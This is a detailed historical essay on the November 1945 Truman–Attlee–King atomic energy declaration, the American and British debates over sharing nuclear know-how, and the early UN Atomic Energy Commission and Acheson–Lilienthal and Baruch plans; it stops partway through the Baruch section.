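# The Truman–Attlee–King Declaration of November 1945 and the First Attempt at International Control of Atomic Energy

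## Why did three governments make a joint offer on atomic energy in November 1945?

President Harry Truman of the United States and Prime Ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and William Lyon Mackenzie King of Canada signed the Agreed Declaration on atomic energy in Washington on 15 November 1945, three months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy and offered to share industrial know-how once there were enforceable safeguards, meaning inspection and other measures to show that nations were using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The declaration began the first attempt at international control, the 1940s term for binding international regulation of atomic weapons and of the materials, plants and knowledge behind them. The attempt failed within a few years, but writers on the governance of artificial intelligence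 have since treated it as a precedent.

### The material and the wartime partnership

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. Very few substances, called fissile, can sustain this reaction. Groves (1945) told the Secretary of War in a briefing, *Atomic Fission Bombs*, that a bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, a newly discovered element.

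Making these materials was the hard part. Uranium-235 is less than one percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically just like the rest, so engineers had to separate the atoms by a tiny difference in weight, in enormous plants. To get plutonium, they had to expose ordinary uranium to neutrons in a reactor and then extract the new element from intensely radioactive fuel. Most of the money that the United States spent on the bomb went into such plants. Much of the physics, however, was in print before the war, and the American government published an outline of the whole project, the Smyth report, in August 1945. In a statement printed in Time magazine, a group called the Atomic Scientists of Chicago said that the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible at all. The distinction between basic scientific information (the physics and chemistry) and practical industrial information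 (how to build and run the plants) therefore recurs throughout the rest of this report.

The United States built the bomb with help from its allies in the Manhattan Project, the Army programme directed by General Leslie Groves. British scientists had pushed the Americans into a full-scale effort, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, and when the Americans cut back the flow of information in 1942, Winston Churchill pressed hard to restore it. This led to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), in which Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. They also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the joint work.

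Britain got less than full partnership. Scientists working on the same problems in the two countries were to share everything, but the committee had to approve each exchange about the design and running of large plants. Churchill also let the American president set the terms of any post-war commercial benefit to Britain. A year later, at Hyde Park, he and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. But Roosevelt did not show the agreement to any of his advisers, and Truman knew nothing of it when he took office in April 1945.

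The consent clause partly explains why the offer of November 1945 was joint. Under the agreement, neither Washington nor London could offer atomic knowledge to Moscow without the other's consent. Canada had not signed the agreement, but a Canadian minister sat on the committee.

### The American argument over Moscow

In July, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told Truman that no control organisation could work if it depended on a police state, and that the United States should consider using its monopoly to change the character of the Soviet state. By September he had given up that idea. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) argued that demanding internal change would only cause resentment. He expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb in four to twenty years whatever the Americans did, and thought the important question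 was whether it would be a willing partner by then. He argued that it would not be if the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

Stimson therefore wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly, after talks with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the consent of all. They might also share the benefits of peaceful atomic power. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations. Stimson called the direct approach the most important point in his programme because he expected nothing tangible from a debate among many small nations. He admitted that the plan was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. He did not say how anyone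 would check that the parties kept their word.

Truman put the question to his cabinet ten days later. Stimson told the meeting that there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). Six others agreed, including Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. He said that if the United States gave this away, it should give away all its war gadgets to be consistent, and he asked whether it would give everything and receive nothing. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying a big stick. Julius Krug agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months for tempers to cool, and two other speakers also favored delay.

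Much of this disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Vinson was attacking a handover of the bomb's secrets, which Stimson had not proposed. Truman cut in to say that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge. Patterson wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that nothing in Stimson's recommendations required the United States to reveal how it produced the weapon. Acheson also wrote to the president in support. He argued that secrecy was futile and that the Soviet leaders might take joint development by the Americans, British and Canadians as a sign of hostility. He therefore advised Truman to open discussions with Moscow and exchange scientific information gradually, with adequate inspection.

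Truman took part of this advice. In his message to Congress of 3 October, he asked for a domestic law on atomic energy and proposed international discussions, first with Britain and Canada and then with other nations. He said these discussions would not cover manufacturing processes. His proposal reversed the emphasis of Stimson's plan, which treated talks with the British only as a preliminary to talks with Moscow. On 8 October Truman told reporters that the United States did not intend to share the technical methods of producing bombs. TASS, the Soviet news agency, sent his remark to Moscow the next day.

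Truman's Secretary of State, James Byrnes, thought even the message went too far. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on 10 October he told his colleagues he had begged Stimson to keep international consultation out of it. He said they first had to see "whether we can work out a decent peace". Navy Secretary James Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

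When the three secretaries met again on 23 October, the disagreement had narrowed to inspection. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Patterson said the scientists agreed that the secret of construction would keep for only five to fifteen years. He commended Stimson's memorandum, which he said rested on good will, exchange of information and a right of visitation. The right of visitation seems to be Patterson's own addition. Byrnes replied that all cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. He said American representatives could hardly move about in Romania and Bulgaria, and conditions in the Soviet Union were considerably worse. He had put this to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer "finally admitted" that the situation was pretty bad.

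Both men had a point. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than four years later, which was sooner than even the scientists' lower estimate and far sooner than the twenty years Groves expected. Secrecy could therefore protect the American monopoly only briefly. But that did not make the Soviet Union any easier to inspect, and nobody in the discussions had an answer to Byrnes on inspection.

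### What Attlee, King and Truman wanted

The meeting was Attlee's idea. He had come to office in July knowing little about the bomb; Byrnes recalled that Churchill had not wished to discuss it with him. In August Attlee formed a small secret committee of ministers on atomic policy. In September, at the suggestion of his Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, he wrote to Truman to ask for a review of the situation the bomb had created. Truman was slow to answer. After Truman's message to Congress, the British wanted a common approach, and Attlee pressed for a meeting until he had a date in November.

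Attlee had two conflicting aims. The first was international control of atomic energy. His party had promised an internationalist foreign policy, and members of Parliament were frightened of the bomb. The second was to restore Britain's wartime partnership with the United States and get the information Britain needed for its own atomic programme. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015), a study of British atomic policy, finds that the delegation had expected to spend the Washington talks on Anglo-American collaboration and to come home with a binding agreement. *Time* reported that the British government was willing, even anxious, to be the junior partner. Attlee was cautious about the Soviet Union. His cabinet had backed him in withholding practical knowledge of the bomb from Moscow. When a Labour member asked whether it was time to call in Russia, he answered that it was better to go by stages,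 according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. He did write to Stalin beforehand to say that the talks would take place, and Stalin sent a brief note of thanks.

King's aims are harder to establish from the American and British papers. Time reported that, after returning to Ottawa, he told Parliament that survival required a form of world government, with "some surrender of national sovereignty", and that the secret of atomic energy must be shared if it was to serve peace. This went much further than Truman or Attlee did in public, though he said it after the declaration.

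On 23 October, less than three weeks before he was to host the talks, Truman had no plan for them. Byrnes could report only that the president had mentioned the visit and "expressed no views on the nature of the discussions". Truman had already distinguished between science and industry, and he had little room to change his position. Roitto cites American surveys in which about 70 percent of the public and 90 percent of Congress opposed sharing atomic secrets.

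### Bush's plan

By November 1945, the question of international control had troubled Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research as director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, for over a year. In September 1944, after hearing Roosevelt talk about Churchill and the bomb, Bush (1944), in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, complained that the president had thought the matter only part way through. He feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union into a secret arms race. He and the chemist James Conant then outlined an alternative based on the free exchange of all scientific information under an international body with unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military facility in the world. According to the Department of Energy, the proposal never reached Roosevelt.

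The memorandum that Bush sent to Byrnes on 5 November 1945 kept these elements but introduced them in stages. First, the nations would set up a body under the United Nations to spread scientific information. The United States would have given up little, since foreign physicists could work out most of the science themselves, and it would have learned whether the Soviet government was willing to open up at all. Second, the nations would gradually introduce inspection, and the United States would release its industrial know-how as inspectors gained access. Third, once inspection worked, the nations holding fissile material would turn it over to peaceful uses such as generating power.

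Diplomats call this staging, which means dividing an agreement into steps and beginning each one only when the step before has built enough confidence. It partly answered Byrnes, whether or not Bush meant it to. If free inspection of the Soviet Union was out of the question in 1945, the Americans could start without it and give up nothing important until it existed. For the Soviet Union, the weakness of staging was that the United States would keep its bombs and plants through the opening steps, while the Soviets would have to let in inspectors before they saw American material leave military hands.

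Bush and Groves saw at least part of that difficulty. Before the talks opened, they sent Byrnes a supplement on what to do "with our bombs in the meantime". In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, they assumed that the United States would go on producing explosive material for the present. At a suitable moment in the talks, it might announce that it would store the material as bars for later use in power plants instead of assembling it into bombs, and that it would invite international inspectors to examine the bars once a workable inspection system existed. The bars would be partial proof of good will, because nobody could use them for a surprise attack.

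The two men wrote that the only drawback was that the United States would need a period of preparation before it could use the material in bombs. The gesture would therefore have been barely binding. Stimson had been ready to halt manufacture, but under this scheme the stockpile would keep growing, and until inspectors arrived the Soviet government would have only an American announcement to rely on. The two men put the idea forward tentatively, as one step of many.

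### Six days in Washington

Attlee landed on Saturday 10 November after a twenty-hour flight and drove to the White House. King arrived ten minutes after him, and the three leaders began talking over lunch, according to Time. On Sunday they continued discussing atomic energy aboard the presidential yacht, the Sequoia, as a photograph in the Truman Library shows.

The talks then leaked, and newspapers reported an "Attlee plan." In the version printed in New Zealand by the Wanganui Chronicle, *Atomic Energy* (1945), the three countries would keep the secret unless Russia first gave a firm account of its policies and objectives. The British delegation considered issuing a denial but decided that this would only lend the story weight. The declaration itself tied the release of know-how to safeguards and made no such political demand on Moscow.

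Roitto writes that nobody had originally planned a declaration and that most of the drafting took place on two days. On 13 November the British handed Byrnes and Lester Pearson, the Canadian ambassador, a text aimed at United Nations control of atomic weapons. The Americans answered with a looser draft that proposed a separate United Nations commission. The British did not much like this proposal, worrying that the Soviet Union could demand detailed technical information on the ground that the commission needed it. Roitto suspects that they also saw the commission as a way to delay. On 14 November the Americans made it even clearer that the commission would have to exist before anyone shared know-how, and the British wrote their last draft accordingly. Bevin, in London, wanted to stop any great power from vetoing the commission's work, but Attlee did not take up the idea.

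Roitto identifies these drafts by delegation, not by author, so it is safer to say that the Americans drafted the main point than to name a person. Bush is the most likely source of the idea. His plan also proposed a United Nations body and sharing science first and know-how later, and he stands behind the three leaders in the Truman Library's photograph of the gathering after the signing. Truman was impatient to finish. Roitto speculates that the reason was the press stories, growing Soviet hostility, or a wish to get away from British drafters who wanted every term defined precisely.

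Truman read the declaration to reporters at 11:05 on the morning of 15 November. That evening the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, cabled home from Washington that the three leaders had in substance decided to "pass the buck" to the United Nations (Evatt 1945, *Evatt to Chifley*). The phrase fits a text that left the design of safeguards to a commission that did not yet exist, though it is a little harsh, since the three could not have set up international control by themselves.

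On 16 November the three leaders also signed a short private memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" among their countries in atomic energy. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from the following month, Patterson explained that there had been no time to write a proper replacement for the Quebec Agreement. At the same meeting the committee reaffirmed its policy of trying to secure exclusive control of the world's uranium deposits, at least until some wider arrangement was in place. Attlee believed that the memorandum entitled Britain to American help with its own plants. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department summary of the dispute, Truman told Attlee in 1946 that he had never understood it that way and that the words covered only basic scientific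 information.

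## What did the declaration offer, and what did it hold back?

The declaration, which Truman read to reporters on 15 November, has nine numbered paragraphs (full text in Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders offered to share basic scientific information at once and industrial know-how conditionally. They did not offer to share the weapons themselves, and wanted the proposed United Nations commission to work out how to abolish them.

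### The argument in nine paragraphs

The leaders began by conceding that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" on their use. If that is right, neither armies nor secrecy can keep a country safe for long, and governments have to seek some kind of agreement. The leaders therefore placed the responsibility on the whole civilised world in paragraph 2, but claimed the initiative for themselves because of their countries' progress in atomic energy.

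Truman, Attlee and King were frank about how little an agreement might achieve. They wrote in paragraph 3 that only preventing war would give complete protection, and that no system of safeguards could "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against a nation bent on aggression. They also warned that other new weapons might prove just as dangerous.

In paragraph 4 the three leaders said they were willing to exchange fundamental science, scientific literature and scientists "with any nation that will fully reciprocate". But in paragraph 5 they said the world already had the basic science it needed for peaceful atomic energy, and they meant to release any further such information too. This somewhat weakened the demand for reciprocity, because a government that kept its own laboratories closed could still read the new American physics in the journals and would lose mainly the exchange of scientists.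 The leaders seem to have hoped that others would follow their example.

The three leaders held back industrial know-how because, they said in paragraph 6, spreading it before there were safeguards might make the problem of the bomb worse. They would share it with other members of the United Nations, on a reciprocal basis, as soon as "effective enforceable safeguards" against destructive use could be devised.

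Paragraph 7 contains the proposal for a commission, which would recommend ways to:

- extend the exchange of basic science to all nations;
- control atomic energy as far as necessary to keep it peaceful;
- eliminate atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- protect states that kept the rules against states that broke them, through inspection and other means.

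Like Bush, the leaders wanted the commission to work in stages. They suggested that it start with the exchange of scientists and scientific information and then develop full knowledge of the world's raw materials. In paragraph 9 they promised to support the United Nations and extend its authority.

### Why they withheld the know-how

Paragraph 6 is based on the technical premise that the military use of atomic energy depends "in large part" on the same methods and processes as industrial use. This was true, because a reactor that burns uranium for power also turns some of it into plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs. The product is also the same, so the bars that Bush and Groves had suggested storing could have ended up in a bomb or a power plant.

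The premise is incomplete, because a country with enough fissile material would still have to design a weapon and make it work. But producing the material was the main obstacle, and understanding the physics was not enough to overcome it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Smyth report as reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes an American project that in January 1942 had incomplete data and only rough guesses about timing. The project's scientists had hardly begun to work out how to apply their data to building and running plants. A foreign government that received the plant designs could skip much of that work.

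Nobody could share the civil know-how without also sharing the military know-how, and nobody could take it back afterwards. Inspectors can count the uranium in a warehouse or seal a plant, but they cannot check what an engineer remembers. The leaders therefore treated the knowledge itself as something to control, alongside the plants and the material.

Secrecy could only gain the three countries time, however, since they had already admitted that no monopoly would last. The policy therefore made sense only if governments could agree on safeguards and put them into operation before the monopoly ended. If the Soviet Union built a bomb first, the secret would lose its value and the three countries would have gained no international control by keeping it.

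### Could anyone have met the condition?

Paragraph 3 of the declaration seems to contradict paragraph 6. According to paragraph 3, no safeguards can guarantee that a determined aggressor will not build a bomb, yet the offer in paragraph 6 to share know-how depends on effective safeguards. If "effective" is read strictly, no safeguards could meet that condition, and the offer was empty.

A more generous reading of paragraph 3 seems better, because it takes account of the words "of itself". Inspection might not stop a cheat, but it might expose one early enough for other states to respond. In paragraph 7 the leaders asked only for safeguards that would protect complying states against "the hazards of violations and evasions", and such safeguards could be effective without being perfect. But the leaders never said how much warning would be enough or who would be responsible for enforcement,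 so anyone who wanted to refuse could still point to paragraph 3.

The declaration did not say who would judge the safeguards. The commission could only make recommendations. One sentence of paragraph 6 called for safeguards "acceptable to all nations", which would have let any government delay the release of information by objecting. The sentence that promised to share the information left those words out and required only that safeguards could be devised. Since the three countries held the information, in practice they would decide when to release it.

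The leaders had also made their offer conditional on safeguards before anyone had designed the rest of the control scheme, which made the safeguards hard to judge. A State Department committee under Acheson, which first met on 14 January 1946, concluded that safeguards were inseparable from the plan to which they belonged, according to the CIA's copy of the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Whether inspection would work depended on what nations could own and what activities they could carry out.

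The stages leave a similar gap. Bush had put inspection second, after the exchange of scientific information. The leaders put knowledge of raw materials second and left inspection, the release of know-how and disarmament out of the sequence. The change can be defended, since every bomb starts with ore and a survey of uranium deposits would have been a modest way to begin looking inside other countries. But neither of the two named stages required the United States to give up any bombs, and a foreign government could not learn from the text whether disarmament would come before, during or after inspection of its own territory.

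The second stage, an exchange of information on raw materials, would have required the three countries to give something up, and there is reason to doubt that they were ready to do so. Their Combined Development Trust, a joint body for buying ore, had already surveyed the world's uranium and thorium. Groves told the Combined Policy Committee in December, according to State Department minutes, that the Trust wanted to mine the high-grade deposits as early as possible and hoped to exhaust those in the Belgian Congo within ten years. He knew of no high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. Early in 1946 a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now in the State Department records, advised against exchanging information on raw materials for the present. This military advice did not bind Truman, but it concerned the second stage he had publicly suggested.

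### Did the offer cost its authors anything?

A sceptic could say that the declaration required almost no sacrifice from the three governments. They shared science that was largely in print but kept the know-how, and they would have the main say in when to release it. They took up neither Stimson's proposal to halt bomb-making nor the idea of storing bomb material in bars. Meanwhile, they asked other nations to open their laboratories and eventually accept inspectors.

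The first step gave little away, partly by design, because a country that withholds know-how can still share it later but cannot take it back once shared. It was reasonable to start with things that nobody would regret sharing. The leaders also publicly committed themselves to more than they had to. They disclaimed a lasting monopoly, accepted the abolition of atomic weapons as a goal and promised commercially valuable information, at a time when most Americans opposed sharing anything.

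I think the sceptic is right about what the three countries gave in November 1945, but not about everything they promised. The value of the promise depended on whoever judged the safeguards acting in good faith, and a suspicious government had no reason to count on that. Oddly, Britain was the first country to lose anything because of the declaration.

### The private promise

While the leaders finished the public text, their advisers negotiated over the wartime partnership. Roitto has reconstructed these talks from British records. At half past nine on 15 November, about an hour and a half before Truman read out the declaration, Patterson met Sir John Anderson, who had come to Washington with Attlee. Anderson told the Americans that Britain would build its own research and production plants. Patterson replied that he would be prepared to recommend leaving Britain free to develop atomic energy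 for industry. In return, Groves repeatedly raised the subject of uranium, including a recent find in South Africa, until the British promised to share raw materials. The Americans added that later legislation might change whatever the two sides agreed.

The next morning they argued over the wording of a short memorandum for the leaders to sign. The draft called for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". Groves wanted to replace the last two words with "basic scientific research", which would have left out the plants. Anderson objected, and Patterson ruled in his favour. Truman and Attlee signed at a quarter past ten, and King signed in Ottawa a day later. The three leaders also agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the Trust should continue in a suitable form, and asked the committee to recommend arrangements.

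Groves got his limit back the same day. He and Anderson drafted a longer paper as the basis for an agreement to replace the one made at Quebec. Roitto reports that this paper applied "full and effective cooperation" only to basic research. The negotiators worked late into the night, and Roitto leaves open whether the contradiction was deliberate. The leaders did not sign the paper. When the Combined Policy Committee discussed it in December, Patterson called it a preliminary working paper, while the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, took it as general guidance for carrying out the leaders' memorandum. The committee asked Groves to draft a formal agreement with a British diplomat and a Canadian.

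The American draft went further than Groves's paper. According to Arneson, it provided for full cooperation in exchanging the information that each country needed for its own programme, which for Britain meant information about building plants. By then the British had announced that they would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the American representatives doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

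At the committee's meeting on 15 February 1946, Byrnes raised a legal objection. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties and international agreements with the organisation, which then publishes them. A new atomic agreement would therefore become public, and the Americans feared this would damage negotiations on international control. Lester Pearson, for Canada, agreed that they could not evade the duty to register.

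Roitto suspects that the objection was a pretext. The Charter had come into force on 24 October 1945, three weeks before Truman and Attlee signed their memorandum, and the Americans were happy to keep receiving uranium under the older secret arrangements. This is a good reason to doubt their motives, but it does not make the objection wrong, since agreements older than the Charter were exempt and a new one would not have been. In April the British tried to get round the objection by recording the terms of cooperation in the committee's minutes, but the Americans and the Canadian member replied that this would still change the basis of the Quebec Agreement. The committee reached deadlock on 15 April.

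### Truman against Attlee

Attlee appealed to Truman the next day. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs that newspapers printed in 1956, includes the two men's messages, though it confusingly gives the name "Agreed Declaration" to the private memorandum of 16 November. Attlee argued that full cooperation could hardly mean less than a full exchange of information and a fair division of the material. The partners had built the large plants in America during the war, so the engineering experience was there, and he thought Britain was entitled to it.

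Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war, and that nobody had told him the new memorandum would do so. "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum," he wrote. He also cited the public declaration of 15 November, in which Britain had joined the United States and Canada in announcing that they would seek international control. He did not want people to say that on the very next morning they had agreed to help Britain build another atomic plant.

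Attlee took until 7 June to answer, partly because he wanted to consult King. He pointed out that the three governments had taken the initiative in November because of their special relationship in atomic energy. He argued that it was not inconsistent to continue that relationship "unless and until it can be replaced by a wider system". The Americans were themselves continuing it in raw materials, and he asked why they should stop pooling information.

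Attlee had the better case on the declaration's wording, because paragraph 6 discussed sharing know-how with other members of the United Nations and did not mention exchanges among the three governments. But the declaration's reasoning gave Truman's position some support. If spreading industrial methods before there were safeguards was dangerous, helping another country produce plutonium was at least awkward, even if that country was an ally, and a Soviet diplomat who learned of it could easily have seen the contradiction.

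Truman's account of the memorandum is harder to accept. He may well have been truthful about his own understanding of it. But his negotiators knew that Britain planned production plants, because Anderson had told them, and Patterson had rejected the limit to basic science that Truman now read into the memorandum.

Canada helped neither side. Acheson (1946) reports in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee urged King to take a strong position and King declined. The Canadian embassy instead wrote that King's understanding was clear from Canada's conduct, since it had given the Americans full information and an American official was permanently stationed at its atomic plant at Chalk River. Acheson saw the letter as a way to avoid giving any interpretation. Even so, if Canada's conduct was the guide, cooperation included plants.

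The public knew nothing of the dispute. DFAT's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946) record that on 3 May Attlee asked a meeting of Commonwealth prime ministers not to disclose that they had discussed atomic energy, because of the "delicate negotiations" with Washington and Ottawa.

### Congress decides

Truman did not answer Attlee's June message at once, because Congress was working on a bill that would settle the question. He signed it on 1 August 1946. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) clearly borrows from the Agreed Declaration. It encourages the spread of scientific information and, in almost exactly the leaders' words, aims to share industrial information on a reciprocal basis once effective and enforceable safeguards "can be devised".

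But in section 10 Congress made the condition stricter. It barred the exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that international safeguards "have been established", so a workable design would no longer be enough. The declaration had not specified who would judge the safeguards, and Congress now gave itself that role.

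Congress also wrote the technical premise of paragraph 6 into law. It defined "restricted data" to include all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate power, except data that a new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment.

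The Act contained no exception for Britain or Canada. A later treaty or an international agreement that Congress approved could override it, but the memorandum of 16 November was neither. Arneson claimed that officials had deliberately kept the Senate uninformed about the wartime partnership. Roitto is less sure, because an edition of the Smyth report published in November 1945 included a British statement about the country's part in the project. It did not mention the Quebec Agreement by name, so senators could have known that the British had helped without knowing what Roosevelt had promised them.

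Britain and the United States continued to share uranium after they stopped sharing information. From July 1946 they divided new ore equally, and since Britain had no large plants yet, its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. This gave the British leverage that the memorandum had not. The Americans reopened talks in late 1947, and in January 1948 the three governments agreed to replace the Quebec Agreement. The new arrangement gave the United States most of the available ore and allowed exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as national laws permitted. Arneson wrote that in practice the United States shared less than the British wanted, chiefly because of the Act.

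## What became of the declaration's ideas at the United Nations?

The three leaders proposed a United Nations commission, work in stages, and the release of know-how in return for safeguards. None of these ideas could make much progress without the Soviet Union, which had taken no part in the Washington talks. The leaders had settled the text without consulting Stalin.

### Moscow, December 1945

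Byrnes tried to repair the omission within two weeks. On 29 November he proposed an agenda for a meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, with the atomic commission as its first item, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)* (1945). The US Department of Energy's *International Control* reports that the Soviet government put the subject last. Stalin was certainly concerned about it, so this looks like a show of unconcern. In August he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on papers from Stalin's files.

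Byrnes also needed an American position, which a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky drafted in early December. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which looks to this history for lessons about AI and other new technologies, the draft was Bush's plan with one crucial change: the nations could begin a new stage before completing the previous one. That way, a dispute over uranium surveys would not have to delay every later stage. But the strict sequence had protected the United States, and without it American engineers might be explaining their plants while inspectors were still waiting to enter the Soviet Union.

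Byrnes outlined his plans to a group of senators shortly before he left for Moscow, and they objected that he might give away secrets before any safeguards were in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe write that Byrnes presented the Cohen–Pasvolsky plan to the Soviets, but the American minutes show him discussing only the commission. Addison (1945), in *Addison to Commonwealth Government*, told the Australians that the United States wanted the General Assembly to set up the commission and receive its reports, with terms of reference based on paragraph 7 of the Agreed Declaration. Byrnes circulated this proposal on 18 December. A footnote in the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) shows that his delegation added a final paragraph two days later. This seems to have been the declaration's sentence on working in stages, which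 Byrnes described on 23 December as a later addition. If so, the first version had left staging out, and the delegation probably restored it because of the senators' protest.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted nearly everything. The US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) records that he agreed the Soviet Union would join the other permanent members of the Security Council and Canada in sponsoring the commission. But he wanted the commission to work under the Council's direction and report to it.

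This condition was important because the General Assembly decided by majority, and most members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, while each of the five permanent members could veto a decision in the Security Council. Byrnes accepted that the commission would report to the Council but objected to the word "direction". He argued that the commission might be unable to move without orders from a Council made up of the same states, according to the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Molotov replied that the Charter gave the Council primary responsibility for security. Bevin worried that the public would think the ministers had forgotten about industry, and proposed a compromise in which the Council could send the commission instructions on matters affecting security. The final agreement was similar and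 made the commission accountable to the Council in such matters.

Moscow thus gained a veto over the commission's proposals, a month after Attlee had declined to pursue Bevin's wish to rule one out. The Department of Energy notes that Soviet cooperation surprised Byrnes. It is less surprising because Molotov had agreed only to a body that could make recommendations to the Security Council, where his government could block them.

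The ministers' communiqué alarmed the senators again. It listed the commission's tasks, starting with the exchange of science and ending with safeguards, and then called for work in separate stages. TIME's *Safety in a Package* treated the four tasks as four stages, which would mean that the Americans disclosed information before any inspections began. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) observed that neither the declaration nor the communiqué clearly gave the order of the stages, "except perhaps by implication". Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, then said in a statement that any disclosure about the bomb should be part of a complete plan for inspection and control. According to the Evening Star's *Second Thoughts* (1945), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, Truman approved the statement beforehand.

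### The commission's mandate

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly passed its first resolution, Resolution 1 (I), which created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The UNAEC's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reprints the commission's terms of reference. They list the four tasks from paragraph 7 of the declaration almost word for word and include the declaration's sentence on working in stages.

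The omissions from the Assembly's resolution matter more. The leaders had suggested two opening stages, the exchange of scientists and then knowledge of raw materials. The resolution required the commission to work in stages but did not specify any. The promise of industrial know-how in return for safeguards is also missing from the commission's tasks, which mention only basic scientific information. The declaration's central bargain remained a promise by three governments, and the commission had no explicit instruction to work out its terms.

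The commission's twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. It decided by majority vote, so no member could veto a proposal there, but a permanent member of the Council that was outvoted could still veto the proposal in the Council.

### Ownership in place of inspection

Before the commission met, the Americans had to decide what to propose, so Acheson's committee asked a board of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. The board delivered the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

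In the US State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants took up the problem Byrnes had raised in October and concluded that inspection would fail even if Moscow allowed it. Their argument was mainly political. If every nation could own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others of building up a reserve for war and would want plants of its own in case they were. Inspectors would have to police a rivalry that the rules encouraged. They would also have to tell peaceful plants from military ones that used the same machinery, so a violation might be only a change of intention.

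The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made fissile material, and do its own research, including research on weapons. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, and an inspector who found one would not have to prove what its owner intended. The Authority's researchers would also know enough to recognise a new route to the bomb, which guards alone might miss.

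The declaration proposed that the three governments share their know-how with other nations that reciprocated, but under the new plan the United States would pass it step by step to an international body. The US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* notes that American commitments had always required appropriate safeguards at each stage, and it devotes a section to showing how the plan would meet that condition. The report leaves the timing of the steps largely to negotiation, and the United States would not stop its atomic work before that body existed.

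The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed and nations seized them, no single country would get them all. This was a sensible precaution for the later stages, but it would not have helped in the early ones, when all the large plants would still be in the United States.

As part of the plan, the consultants proposed that nations run some reactors themselves on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it useless in bombs. Because the two isotopes are chemically alike, separating them would take a large plant that inspectors could notice. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible, which is right about plutonium but too strong about uranium. The heavier plutonium isotope that builds up in a reactor makes a bomb harder to design but does not prevent one. Uranium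 fuel with enough uranium-238 in it cannot explode, although a country with an enrichment plant can remove the excess. The line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less secure than the consultants had believed, and many national reactors would have needed the close inspection that the consultants had hoped to avoid.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan, which he did at the commission's first meeting on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but changed much else. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry under the Authority's supervision and required a survey of raw materials as the first step. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

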